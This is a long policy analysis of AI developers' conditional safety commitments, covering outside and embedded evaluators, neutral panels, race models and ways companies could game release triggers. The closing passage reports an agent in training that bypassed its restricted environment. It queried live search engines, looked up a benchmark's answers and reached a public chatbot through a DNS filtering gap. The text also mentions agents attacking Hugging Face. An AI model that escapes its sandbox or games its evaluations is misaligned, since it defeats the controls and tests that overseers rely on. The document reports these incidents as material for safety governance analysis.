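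Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so METR's best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed an early-warning threshold.

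If Anthropic reached Cotra's conclusion, its model would count as highly capable. An outside review might then be required, and the company would have to delay if it had a clear lead but no strong safety argument. METR's opinion could not trigger either requirement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy.

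Readers couldn't settle the matter themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing a roadmap to faster progress would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He has a point, since an account of what was accelerating Alder's research would help Birch catch up. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and which of its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

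### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They can find documents the company would not have thought, or wanted, to hand over. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with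 colleagues who work on the same risks.

METR may publish its findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public without revealing what they cover. These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

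Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Those in the middle tier receive less access but may also publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

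Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank regulators, who keep examiners permanently inside the largest banks. METR has comparable access but less authority. A bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they report to an agency that can order it to change course, whereas Anthropic chose METR, which can sanction it only through publicity.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documents. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment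 tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish what it finds.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to place six people at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to the scope of their project. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi also quotes a rule that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

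Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week. If Apollo could find the gap in the logs, it could report the outage. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited the conclusions. That is much better than silence, but it gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal.

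NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. thezvi agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and hopes OpenAI will move from the pilot to something stronger.

### Public authorities

A public authority with the right legal powers could block a company's release, but governments have mostly acted after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents and perhaps to change its practices, but a court may take years to decide whether a release was safe.

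An authority that approves models in advance would need experts who could judge a safety case, and most of those experts work for the companies it would regulate. Embedded evaluators might supply some of the expertise. Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would cover auditing and embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

Officials also have their own biases. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of China might be too quick to believe that a Chinese rival is close, much as the US Air Force favoured high estimates of Soviet missiles. After a serious accident, the same government might refuse to approve anything.

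| Who decides | What they can see | Can they stop a release? | What might bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Everything inside the company, little about rivals | Yes | Revenue, and confidence in their own work |
| Board or trust | Mostly what the executives show them | Yes, but Anthropic's normally hears after the decision | Dependence on the executives, and for directors the company's finances |
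| Outside reviewers | The report, supporting evidence and answers to questions | No, but they can publish | Hope of further access or fees |
| Embedded evaluators | Much of what employees see, with some exclusions | No, but they can publish | Hope of further access, and friendship with the staff |
| Public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand, possibly from several companies | Yes, where the law allows it | Politics, national rivalry and reliance on industry experts |

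### Alder can open its own records but not Birch's

Alder holds the evidence for its safety case, so it can let any of these people examine it. If Alder refuses, they can count the refusal against it. But the evidence for a rival condition is at Birch, which has no obligation to Alder and may prefer not to disclose it. METR's team can learn a great deal at Anthropic about Anthropic's models, but it would find little there about OpenAI's unreleased models beyond Anthropic's guesses.

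If a competitor keeps its work secret, the effect depends on how the rule is worded. OpenAI would keep its safeguards in place because it could not confirm what the competitor had built, while Anthropic would be free to continue because it could not be sure of its lead.

A public statement from Birch might not help much, because Birch could exaggerate its progress to impress investors or understate it to avoid attention from regulators. An outside evaluator at Birch could check the claim, but would need Birch's permission to tell Alder the result.

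### A neutral body that announces only the answer

The developers could instead give confidential data to a body that none of them controls, and that body would tell them only whether the condition had been met. For example, Alder, Birch and four other companies could set up a panel for Alder's pathogen threshold.

1. The companies agree on the question before anyone knows the answer. Here, it is whether another member has a model past the threshold, or will have one within three months, without safeguards that withstand attack.
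2. Each company gives the panel its results on a common test, the dates and sizes of its current training runs, and the record of attacks on its safeguards. A senior executive certifies that the information is complete.
3. The panel's staff visit each company and rerun a sample of the tests on its premises, so the model's weights never leave the building.
4. A few people compare the results. Nobody else on the panel sees data from more than one company.
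5. The panel announces that the condition is met, that it is not met, or that the evidence is insufficient. If the evidence is insufficient, the restriction stays in place.
6. The answer expires after 30 days, because a company can gain or lose a lead within weeks.

Birch will reach the capability in month six, so the panel should first find the condition met in month three. Alder may then release its model without learning which rival was close or how that rival trained its model. If Birch had good safeguards, the panel would find the condition unmet, and Alder would have to wait for its own filters.

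METR has run something like the first half of this process. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, it assessed risks at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI under agreements that its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped to structure and negotiate. METR let the companies comment before publication, offered them a way to leave silently, and tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between them. These terms made sense for persuading companies to join a voluntary pilot, but a panel judging whether a rival is close would have to compare companies. It also couldn't allow silent exits, since the company most likely to leave might be the one that was secretly close.

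#### Trade secrets

The panel could borrow some of METR's precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

However, the panel's answer would reveal something about rivals' progress. If Alder and Birch were the only members and the panel found that a rival was close, Alder would know it was Birch. With five possible rivals, Alder would learn only that at least one of them was close. Alder could learn more by asking repeated questions. If Birch could be anywhere up to 16 months behind, Alder could find the lag to within a month with four yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range. The panel should therefore answer one fixed question on fixed dates.

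Cryptography could let the companies compute the answer together without showing their data to anyone, including the panel. But a company could enter false data, so the panel would still have to inspect.

#### Competition law

American and European competition law both limit what competitors may tell one another about their plans, and companies can't avoid those limits just by using an intermediary. Planned release dates are especially sensitive. A competition authority might also see a shared decision to hold products back as an agreement to restrict supply, even if its purpose was safety.

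In 1996, American antitrust agencies issued guidance on when they considered data sharing in health care safe. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each published statistic, and none could account for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023, but Alder's panel would have struggled to satisfy it anyway, because data more than three months old would be nearly useless for deciding whether Birch was three months away.

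The companies could lower the legal risk by not sharing prices or customer information with the panel and by letting each member decide for itself how to act on the panel's answer. In the United States, they could also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge the scheme. A favourable reply would not prevent private lawsuits, so a law requiring companies to report to the panel would protect them better. Such a law would also prevent a company from leaving when the panel's answer became inconvenient.

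#### Appeals and mistakes

If the panel found that no rival was close, Alder might want to appeal but could not see the evidence. In some British national security cases, a special advocate can see secret material and argue on behalf of a person who can't, and Alder could have one too. People who had not taken part in the original finding should hear the appeal within perhaps two weeks, and the restriction should remain in force until they decide.

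Wrongly finding that a rival is close could do much more harm than overlooking one. If the panel overlooks a close rival, Alder loses some sales, and the panel can correct itself at the next review. If the panel wrongly finds that a rival is close, Alder may release a dangerous ability that nobody else could have supplied. Alder can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A finding about a rival should therefore permit only releases that Alder can reverse, and a correction should restore the restriction the same day. Restoring it would still not undo what users had already learned about making pathogens.

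The panel also can't confirm how close companies that don't join are. It could find that no member was close to a capability that a foreign developer was about to release.

### What states could learn from chips and data centres

A government usually can't make a foreign company open its records, but it may be able to monitor the computing power the company uses. Satellite images can show new data centres and their cooling equipment and power connections. If both governments agreed, inspectors could count chips, check serial numbers against manufacturers' sales records, and read electricity meters. More intrusive monitoring could record when large numbers of chips worked together on one task.

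Such monitoring works best against very large projects. Microsoft's training run used 16,000 chips for 38 days. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would have needed about 32 megawatts. A country that hid 1,000 similar chips would need only about 2 megawatts, which would be much harder to notice, but the same run would take 608 days.

Inspectors confident that a rival had no more than 1,000 hidden chips could therefore rule out a secret run of that size in the past year, provided the rival's methods were no better than Microsoft's. That would be useful evidence of a lead, but it would weaken as developers learned to train equally good models with less computing power. If efficiency tripled in a year, as in the example Anthropic uses to define its threshold, a run begun a year later on the same hidden chips would take only about 200 days. Copying a stronger model's outputs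 could shorten it further.

Monitoring chips by location also has a gap, because companies can rent chips abroad. An inspector who counted only the chips in China would miss those that Chinese companies used elsewhere, and might attribute to China the chips that foreign companies rented there. Monitors would need customer records from cloud companies as well.

Even a full count of chips would not show whether they were being used to train models or to serve customers. Reinforcement learning makes the two uses harder to tell apart, because a model in training also generates many answers and actions. Workload logs could help, but they would reveal more of the company's secrets to an inspector and still would not show whether Birch's safeguards worked.

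## How rival conditions affect total risk and racing

Suppose an honest panel has announced that Birch is three months away. This meets the condition in Alder's rule, but it justifies a release only if Alder would do more harm by waiting than by releasing. Whether it would depends on the kind of danger and on how other developers react.

### What a developer gives up by stopping alone

Anthropic argues against pausing alone because doing so leaves the lead to careless rivals, and this argument applies to Alder too. If Alder stops, customers, investors and researchers may move to Birch, and Alder's safety researchers will have only older models to study. Governments may also listen less to a company that has fallen behind, and a proposal that everyone slow down is more credible from a company that could still win.

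*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the race to AGI, makes a version of this argument. It describes a "Saviour's Trap", which can arise when competitors' systems differ in how likely they are to be misaligned. A developer that thinks its own system is safer has an extra reason to reach AGI first, and two competing developers can both think this about their own systems.

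Suppose, for illustration, that Birch alone would create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and that Alder's system would add an independent 2 percent chance. If Alder continues and has no effect on Birch, the total risk is 11.8 percent. To bring the total back to 10 percent, Alder's research and influence would have to cut Birch's risk to about 8.2 percent, a reduction of nearly a fifth. That is plausible if Birch copies the safety methods Alder publishes, but not if Birch has ignored them so far. If Birch would take a little more care once Alder stopped chasing it, lowering its risk to 9 percent, Alder would have to cut Birch's risk to about 7.1 percent to justify continuing.

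*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how rivals might respond to one company's restraint. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a loss of control at any of them ruins all three. When they race, each uses half its computing power this way, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan took that figure from another group's scenario and does not present it as an estimate.

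If one company cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 percent to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if a common rule held all three companies to the same low level. A lone pause therefore achieves about 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would. It is a poor substitute for a common rule, but anyone who calls it useless has to explain why rivals would not slow down at all.

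If one company slows down slightly, its rivals might speed up. In Gan's model, their response depends on how large the prize is compared with what each company keeps whether it wins or loses. With three companies, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times that amount, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Nobody knows this ratio for the real industry.

There is also reason to partly discount the claim that a developer must keep going to do safety research. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept their original speed, but they race faster, which brings it back up to 66 percent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing leaves less time for safety work at each level of capability, including work that AI systems of that level could help with. If Alder continued, it would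 have better models to study but fewer months to study each one.

### How small additions make a large total

If five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 percent. If any one of them stopped, the total would fall only to 7.8 percent, so each developer can truthfully report that it adds less than 2 percentage points.

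| Developers, each with a 2% risk | Total risk | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.00 points |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.96 points |
| 5 | 9.6% | 1.84 points |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.67 points |
| 20 | 33.2% | 1.36 points |

Each new developer adds less to total risk than the one before, because some of the catastrophes it might cause would happen anyway. A rule with a fixed limit on marginal risk therefore becomes more permissive as the world becomes more dangerous. If Alder may add no more than 1 percentage point, a system with a 2 percent risk of causing a catastrophe fails the test when no other system poses a risk, but passes once other developers' systems have a combined risk of 50 percent.

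Marginal risk is still the right measure if the other four developers will go ahead whatever Alder does. Alder can then prevent only 1.84 points of risk, and the benefits of its model might outweigh that. The reasoning fails when the others' decisions depend on Alder's. It also fails when all five make the same calculation, because each accepts a small addition and together they reach a total that none of them would have chosen.

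A better rule would also require an estimate of the total risk if every developer relying on the same argument went ahead. If the limit for the whole industry were 5 percent, two developers could proceed, at a total risk of 4.0 percent, but a third would raise the total to 5.9 percent. The drawback is that someone would have to decide which two developers could proceed.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much risk arises because each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If each company counted that danger in full but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each company still ignored part of the danger, the risk would fall to 12 percent, so competition contributes more to the risk in this version. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk, however, the ignored danger accounts for slightly more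 than half of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes. Making developers answer for all the danger they add would therefore reduce the risk considerably, but they would still have a commercial reason to hurry.

### Why the argument works better for misuse

Someone who wants help making a pathogen needs only one model that will give it. Without working safeguards, Alder's model carries a yearly risk of 2 percent. If the same attackers can choose among five such models, the risk is still about 2 percent. When one developer withdraws its model, the attackers use another.

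Loss of control is different because Birch's failure to control its system doesn't make Alder's system any safer, so each additional system adds another chance of disaster.

| | Misuse by the same attackers | Independent loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk with one developer | 2% | 2% |
| Total risk with five developers | 2% | 9.6% |
| Reduction if one of the five stops | None | 1.8 points |
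| Reduction if all five stop | 2 points | 9.6 points |

Marginal-risk reasoning is therefore strongest for misuse. But in that column, each of the five developers can correctly say that withdrawing alone would change nothing, so by this reasoning none of them is responsible for a 2 percent risk that they could remove by acting together.

Even for misuse, a second unguarded model usually adds some risk. It may be cheaper, easier to use, or better at the step where attackers get stuck, which is why Alder's release raised the total from 2 percent to 2.3 percent in the earlier example. A second model also makes the danger harder to end. If there is an even chance that a court will shut down Birch's service as soon as Alder releases its model, then half the time Alder will be the only source left, so its expected contribution is at least 1 percentage point. If Birch had published its weights,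 no court could undo that, and Alder's argument would be stronger.

Loss-of-control risks may be less independent than the table assumes. Developers copy each other's methods and train on each other's outputs, so all five systems could have the same flaw. If the systems could only fail together, the total risk would be 2 percent, and one developer's withdrawal would again achieve nothing. The risks are probably partly independent, but a developer that cites shared risk to justify a release should have to show that its system has the same flaws as its rivals' systems, even though those flaws weaken the case for releasing it.

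A rival condition should thus be easier to invoke for misuse than for loss of control. Anthropic's policy is nearly the reverse. Its safeguards against known biological weapons are unconditional, while its duty to delay a highly capable model ends if it loses its lead. This is probably because Anthropic already has the weapons safeguards but doesn't know how to build everything it would need to meet the standard for highly capable models. OpenAI's requirement that an adjustment not meaningfully raise overall risk could distinguish misuse from loss of control, if the company applied it strictly.

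### How much time a lead buys

Now suppose Alder has a five-month lead and a rule that ends its delay when the lead falls to three months. Birch gets a month closer every month Alder waits, so the delay lasts two months. If Alder needs six months to build its safety case, it will be a third of the way through when its duty to wait ends.

The length of the delay also depends on how Birch responds. If Birch's speed is 1 at its usual pace, then

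delay = (lead at the usual pace ÷ Birch's speed) − the lead at which the duty ends.

At half speed, Birch needs ten months to make the same progress, so Alder waits seven months. If Birch works a quarter faster than its original speed, it needs four months and Alder waits one.

| Alder's lead at Birch's usual pace | Delay if Birch speeds up by a quarter | Delay if Birch keeps its pace | Delay if Birch slows to half speed |
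|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | None | 3 months |
| 5 months | 1 month | 2 months | 7 months |
| 9 months | 4.2 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 12 months | 6.6 months | 9 months | 21 months |

Suppose a clause lets Alder proceed without a finished safety case once Birch is within three months of it. If Birch keeps its pace, Alder needs a nine-month lead to finish a six-month safety case before the clause applies. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so the clause would often require no delay.

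How the lead is measured also affects how long Alder waits. Suppose Birch slows to half speed, but the people measuring Alder's lead still convert test scores into months at the old rate. They will see the lead fall from five months to three after four months, and Alder will stop waiting before its safety case is ready. A rule should therefore specify whether the lead means the time a rival still needs or the progress it still has to make.

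A developer can also use its lead only once. After a two-month delay Alder is three months ahead, and if both companies then move at the same speed, it will still be three months ahead at the next dangerous capability, where the rule will give it no time for another delay. This is a reason to keep the lead for the most dangerous stage. In Gan's calibration, for example, three quarters of the total hazard at full speed falls in the last three of 18 months. But a developer can always say that the most dangerous stage is still to come, and so never use its lead.

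Alder can make better use of a short lead by starting its safety case early. If it starts four months before training ends, a two-month delay is enough. But its staff must then do much of the work before the finished model exists, and some of that work will be wasted if the model differs from what they expected.

### Clauses that release each other

So far Birch has been careless. Suppose another developer, Cedar, is as careful as Alder and has the same rule, which allows it to release a dangerous model if a rival is within three months of the same capability. Alder and Cedar finish their models in the same week. Each is allowed to release because the other is close, and both do, though each would have waited if the other had. The public now faces two dangerous models instead of none, although neither developer has lied or broken a rule.

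This can happen because a forecast is enough to trigger the clause. One solution is to require that a rival release its model first. Alder and Cedar would then keep waiting, though a single release by Birch would let both proceed. Another solution is to ignore rivals that are holding back. Alder would then need to know that Cedar was waiting and why, and competition law may make it risky for Cedar to tell Alder directly.

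OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's also helps. If two companies made this promise, they could not both use each other as the excuse, because each would need more protective safeguards than the other. Both could still use Birch as the excuse.

Clauses can also spread good safeguards. Williams and Freund welcome Anthropic's promise to try to match competitors' better safeguards as support for a "race to the top". Such matching could be valuable under the misuse calculation. Suppose Alder's filters fail in 10 percent of attempts and Cedar's in 2 percent. Attackers will use Alder's model, so the yearly risk is 0.2 percent, a tenth of what it would be with no filters, and Cedar's better filters do not reduce it further. Once Alder matches them, the risk falls to 0.04 percent.

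But Anthropic's promise doesn't cover safeguards that cost significantly more, which limits how many safeguards can spread this way. For example, a competitor with the same clause could decline to copy OpenAI's monitoring because it needs extra computing power. A developer with no matching clause can ignore the improvement, and attackers will then choose its model.

### The original race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how much risk competing teams would take to build the first powerful AI. Their best-known finding is that the teams can become more dangerous when they know more about each other. This is relevant to rival conditions because they require developers to find out about their rivals.

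In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability matter more, and a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety.

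A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

They solve the model three times. When no team knows any capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take more risk. When everyone knows everything, the leading team wins, and its safety depends on its margin over the team in second place, Δ:

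s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it took more care, the team behind would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake it. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe without being overtaken.

These are the chances of disaster for two teams in two settings, calculated from the paper's formulas:

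| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in both rows when teams know nothing, but that includes not knowing their own ability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A developer today can test its own models, so the last two columns are the relevant ones to compare for a rival condition. Learning about rivals raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second. In this model, the effect of learning about rivals depends on how hostile the teams are and how much they gain by cutting corners.

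Other assumptions also limit what we can learn from the model about rival conditions. A rival condition is a plan for reacting to what others do, but each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can't change it after seeing the others' choices. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so the model leaves out the case in which any of five systems could cause one. Teams also can't make agreements.

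### Later models

Several of the later models are about rival countries. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. In their plain-language summary, *Information in risky technology races*, they add that public knowledge keeps a state from wrongly believing it is behind and starting a dangerous race as a result. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning.

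In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, hostility and the size of the gap between rivals also matter. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing rival is not very capable, the trailing rival does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Under those conditions, a leader that assumed its rival would rush ahead might give up its restraint for no reason.

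Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come closest to modelling a rival condition. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, g, which is slower than full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge.

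In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. They summarise the danger of racing as a single hazard rate and compare it with two cutoffs. If the hazard rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown together. If it is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but the firms can still sustain pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety knowledge. Between the cutoffs, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

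With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level each get a payoff of 0.40 if they slow down together and about 0.345 if they race. If one firm starts slightly ahead, it gets 0.340 if it slows down for a while and its rival does not, and 0.345 if it races. Slowing down alone lowers its payoff by less than 2 percent, but that is enough to make it race, even though both firms would do better by slowing down together.

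More information helps in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can race in secret while its rival keeps to the slower pace. At g = 0.5, six hidden months would put it ahead by three months of full-speed progress before the rival could respond. The longer firms can hide their work, the harder it is to sustain a joint slowdown, at least when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this period. Their result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' largely because firms in their model can respond to what they learn.

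One strategy that keeps both firms slow is for each to promise to develop slowly as long as the other does, and to race once the other is known to have started racing. This kind of rival condition reduces racing because each firm knows it would lose by going first. It works only if the trigger is something the rival has done. If a forecast were enough, a firm could start racing because it suspected the other was about to, so going slowly would no longer keep a rival from racing.

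The model is simplified. It includes only two firms and assumes that safety knowledge grows regardless of how much they spend on it. Both firms racing also remains a possible outcome when they can hide their progress, so transparency makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries might accept a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing reduces safety from 1 to 0.85. If a disaster is worth 0 and two equal countries that both pause have equal chances of winning, each can expect 1 − W/2 from pausing. A country that raced could get at most 0.85, even if it was certain to win, so neither would want to race if W was below 0.3. The argument fails for someone who thinks the winner takes everything, because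 W is then close to 1.

A leader might also share other technical discoveries with its rival if the rival agrees not to pursue the dangerous one, as in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). When being first is very valuable, this works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and rival. Alder could try it with Birch if the shared knowledge did not bring Birch closer to the pathogen capability.

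### How developers could game the triggers

The simplest way to avoid a restriction is never to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. Alder could run fewer tests, stop trying to draw out the model's abilities once the results looked worrying, or read an ambiguous result as a pass. Suppose a delay would cost Alder $2 billion and outsiders would discover the concealment one time in four. Honesty would then be cheaper only if Alder expected to lose more than $8 billion when caught.

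One remedy is to presume that a model has crossed the threshold once it reaches a certain general score or amount of training, unless the developer shows otherwise. Alder would then gain nothing by skipping a test, but some harmless models would be delayed by tests they didn't need. Another remedy is to require only disclosure at the threshold. Developers would then lose little by declaring that a model had crossed it, but the public would have less protection.

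A developer could also exaggerate a rival's progress. Alder could do this simply by letting its most pessimistic analyst make the final estimate of how close Birch is. An outside body could confirm the claim first, but if Birch really was close, Alder might lose its market while it waited. Publishing each forecast and scoring it later would avoid that delay. If only one in four of Alder's past warnings that a rival was within three months had come true, the board should treat the next one as having about a 25 percent chance of being right. But scores take months to accumulate and can't undo a release that relied on a false warning.

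Finally, a developer could falsely claim to be ahead. Suppose Birch wants to release a model but has promised its investors that it won't be the first to release one so dangerous. It claims to have already built such a model. Under Alder's clause, Birch now counts as close, so Alder releases its own model. Birch can then finish its model and release it too, truthfully saying that Alder went first. A false claim could also persuade a company with a clause like the one in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing and help the developer that made the claim.

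The best remedy is to require a developer that announces a dangerous capability to take on every duty that comes with it immediately, including outside tests and tight security. Rivals would ignore the claim until the tests confirmed it. A false claim would then put Birch under the restrictions without freeing Alder from them. But honest companies would say less about their progress, and Alder would have to ignore a true claim if Birch refused to be tested.

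Birch might hide its progress so that Alder would keep waiting while Birch caught up. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, find that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing breakthroughs. Their paper is about innovation in general, but the incentive would be even stronger under a rule that made the leader wait only while it believed it had a lead. Regular reports to a neutral body would make progress harder to hide, but would also give one more organisation secrets to protect.

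| Tactic | What the developer gains | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not declaring a threshold | Avoids the restriction | Presume the model has crossed it unless tests show otherwise | Delays some harmless models |
| Exaggerating a rival's progress | Ends its own delay early | Outside confirmation, and public scoring of past forecasts | Slow when the rival really is close |
| Announcing a false lead | Makes rivals release first or give up | Apply the duties that go with the claimed capability, and wait for tests | Companies disclose less, and rivals must ignore some true claims |
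| Hiding real progress | Keeps the leader waiting | Regular reports to a neutral body | More people hold sensitive information |

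## How companies acted in 2026 when safety and competition conflicted

In several of the race models, a company does better by racing unless it can count on its rivals to slow down too. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without that assurance. Their decisions offer some evidence on whether written conditions guide what companies do. If the conditions do guide them, a company should be able to name the trigger it acted on, stop the work its rule covers, and start again only when it has met a condition it had set in advance.

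### OpenAI's pause in August

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It said it did so because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

The two-week pause was part of a wider slowdown. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It gave safety and alignment work priority for the new, more secure environments. When OpenAI published its account, a significant number of Astra workloads had not yet been moved,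 and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Outsiders could check some of OpenAI's conditions for resuming more easily than others. A paused Astra workload had to meet a new security standard, which OpenAI partly described. The largest run had to wait for "more evidence of alignment", but OpenAI didn't specify how much. It restarted that run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI may have had excellent evidence by then, but outsiders couldn't check it against a standard set in advance.

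OpenAI's framework influenced the decision. The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI tightened its controls when it knew only that Astra might have that capability, and from 7 August it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. But it allowed some Astra training to continue under the new controls. In a later post, OpenAI said the pause carried out a more general commitment to slow or stop work that it cannot sufficiently safeguard when continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. That commitment has no threshold, so OpenAI decides case by case when it applies.

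### The September pause and how it ended

By early September, OpenAI was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had discussed the idea at a staff meeting, though agreement looked difficult. Nine days after that article, another incident led OpenAI to pause alone.

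An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query live search engines, but this failed. It then guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and searched a copy of the benchmark's questions for the answer. It eventually reached a public chatbot through a gap it found in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into network addresses.

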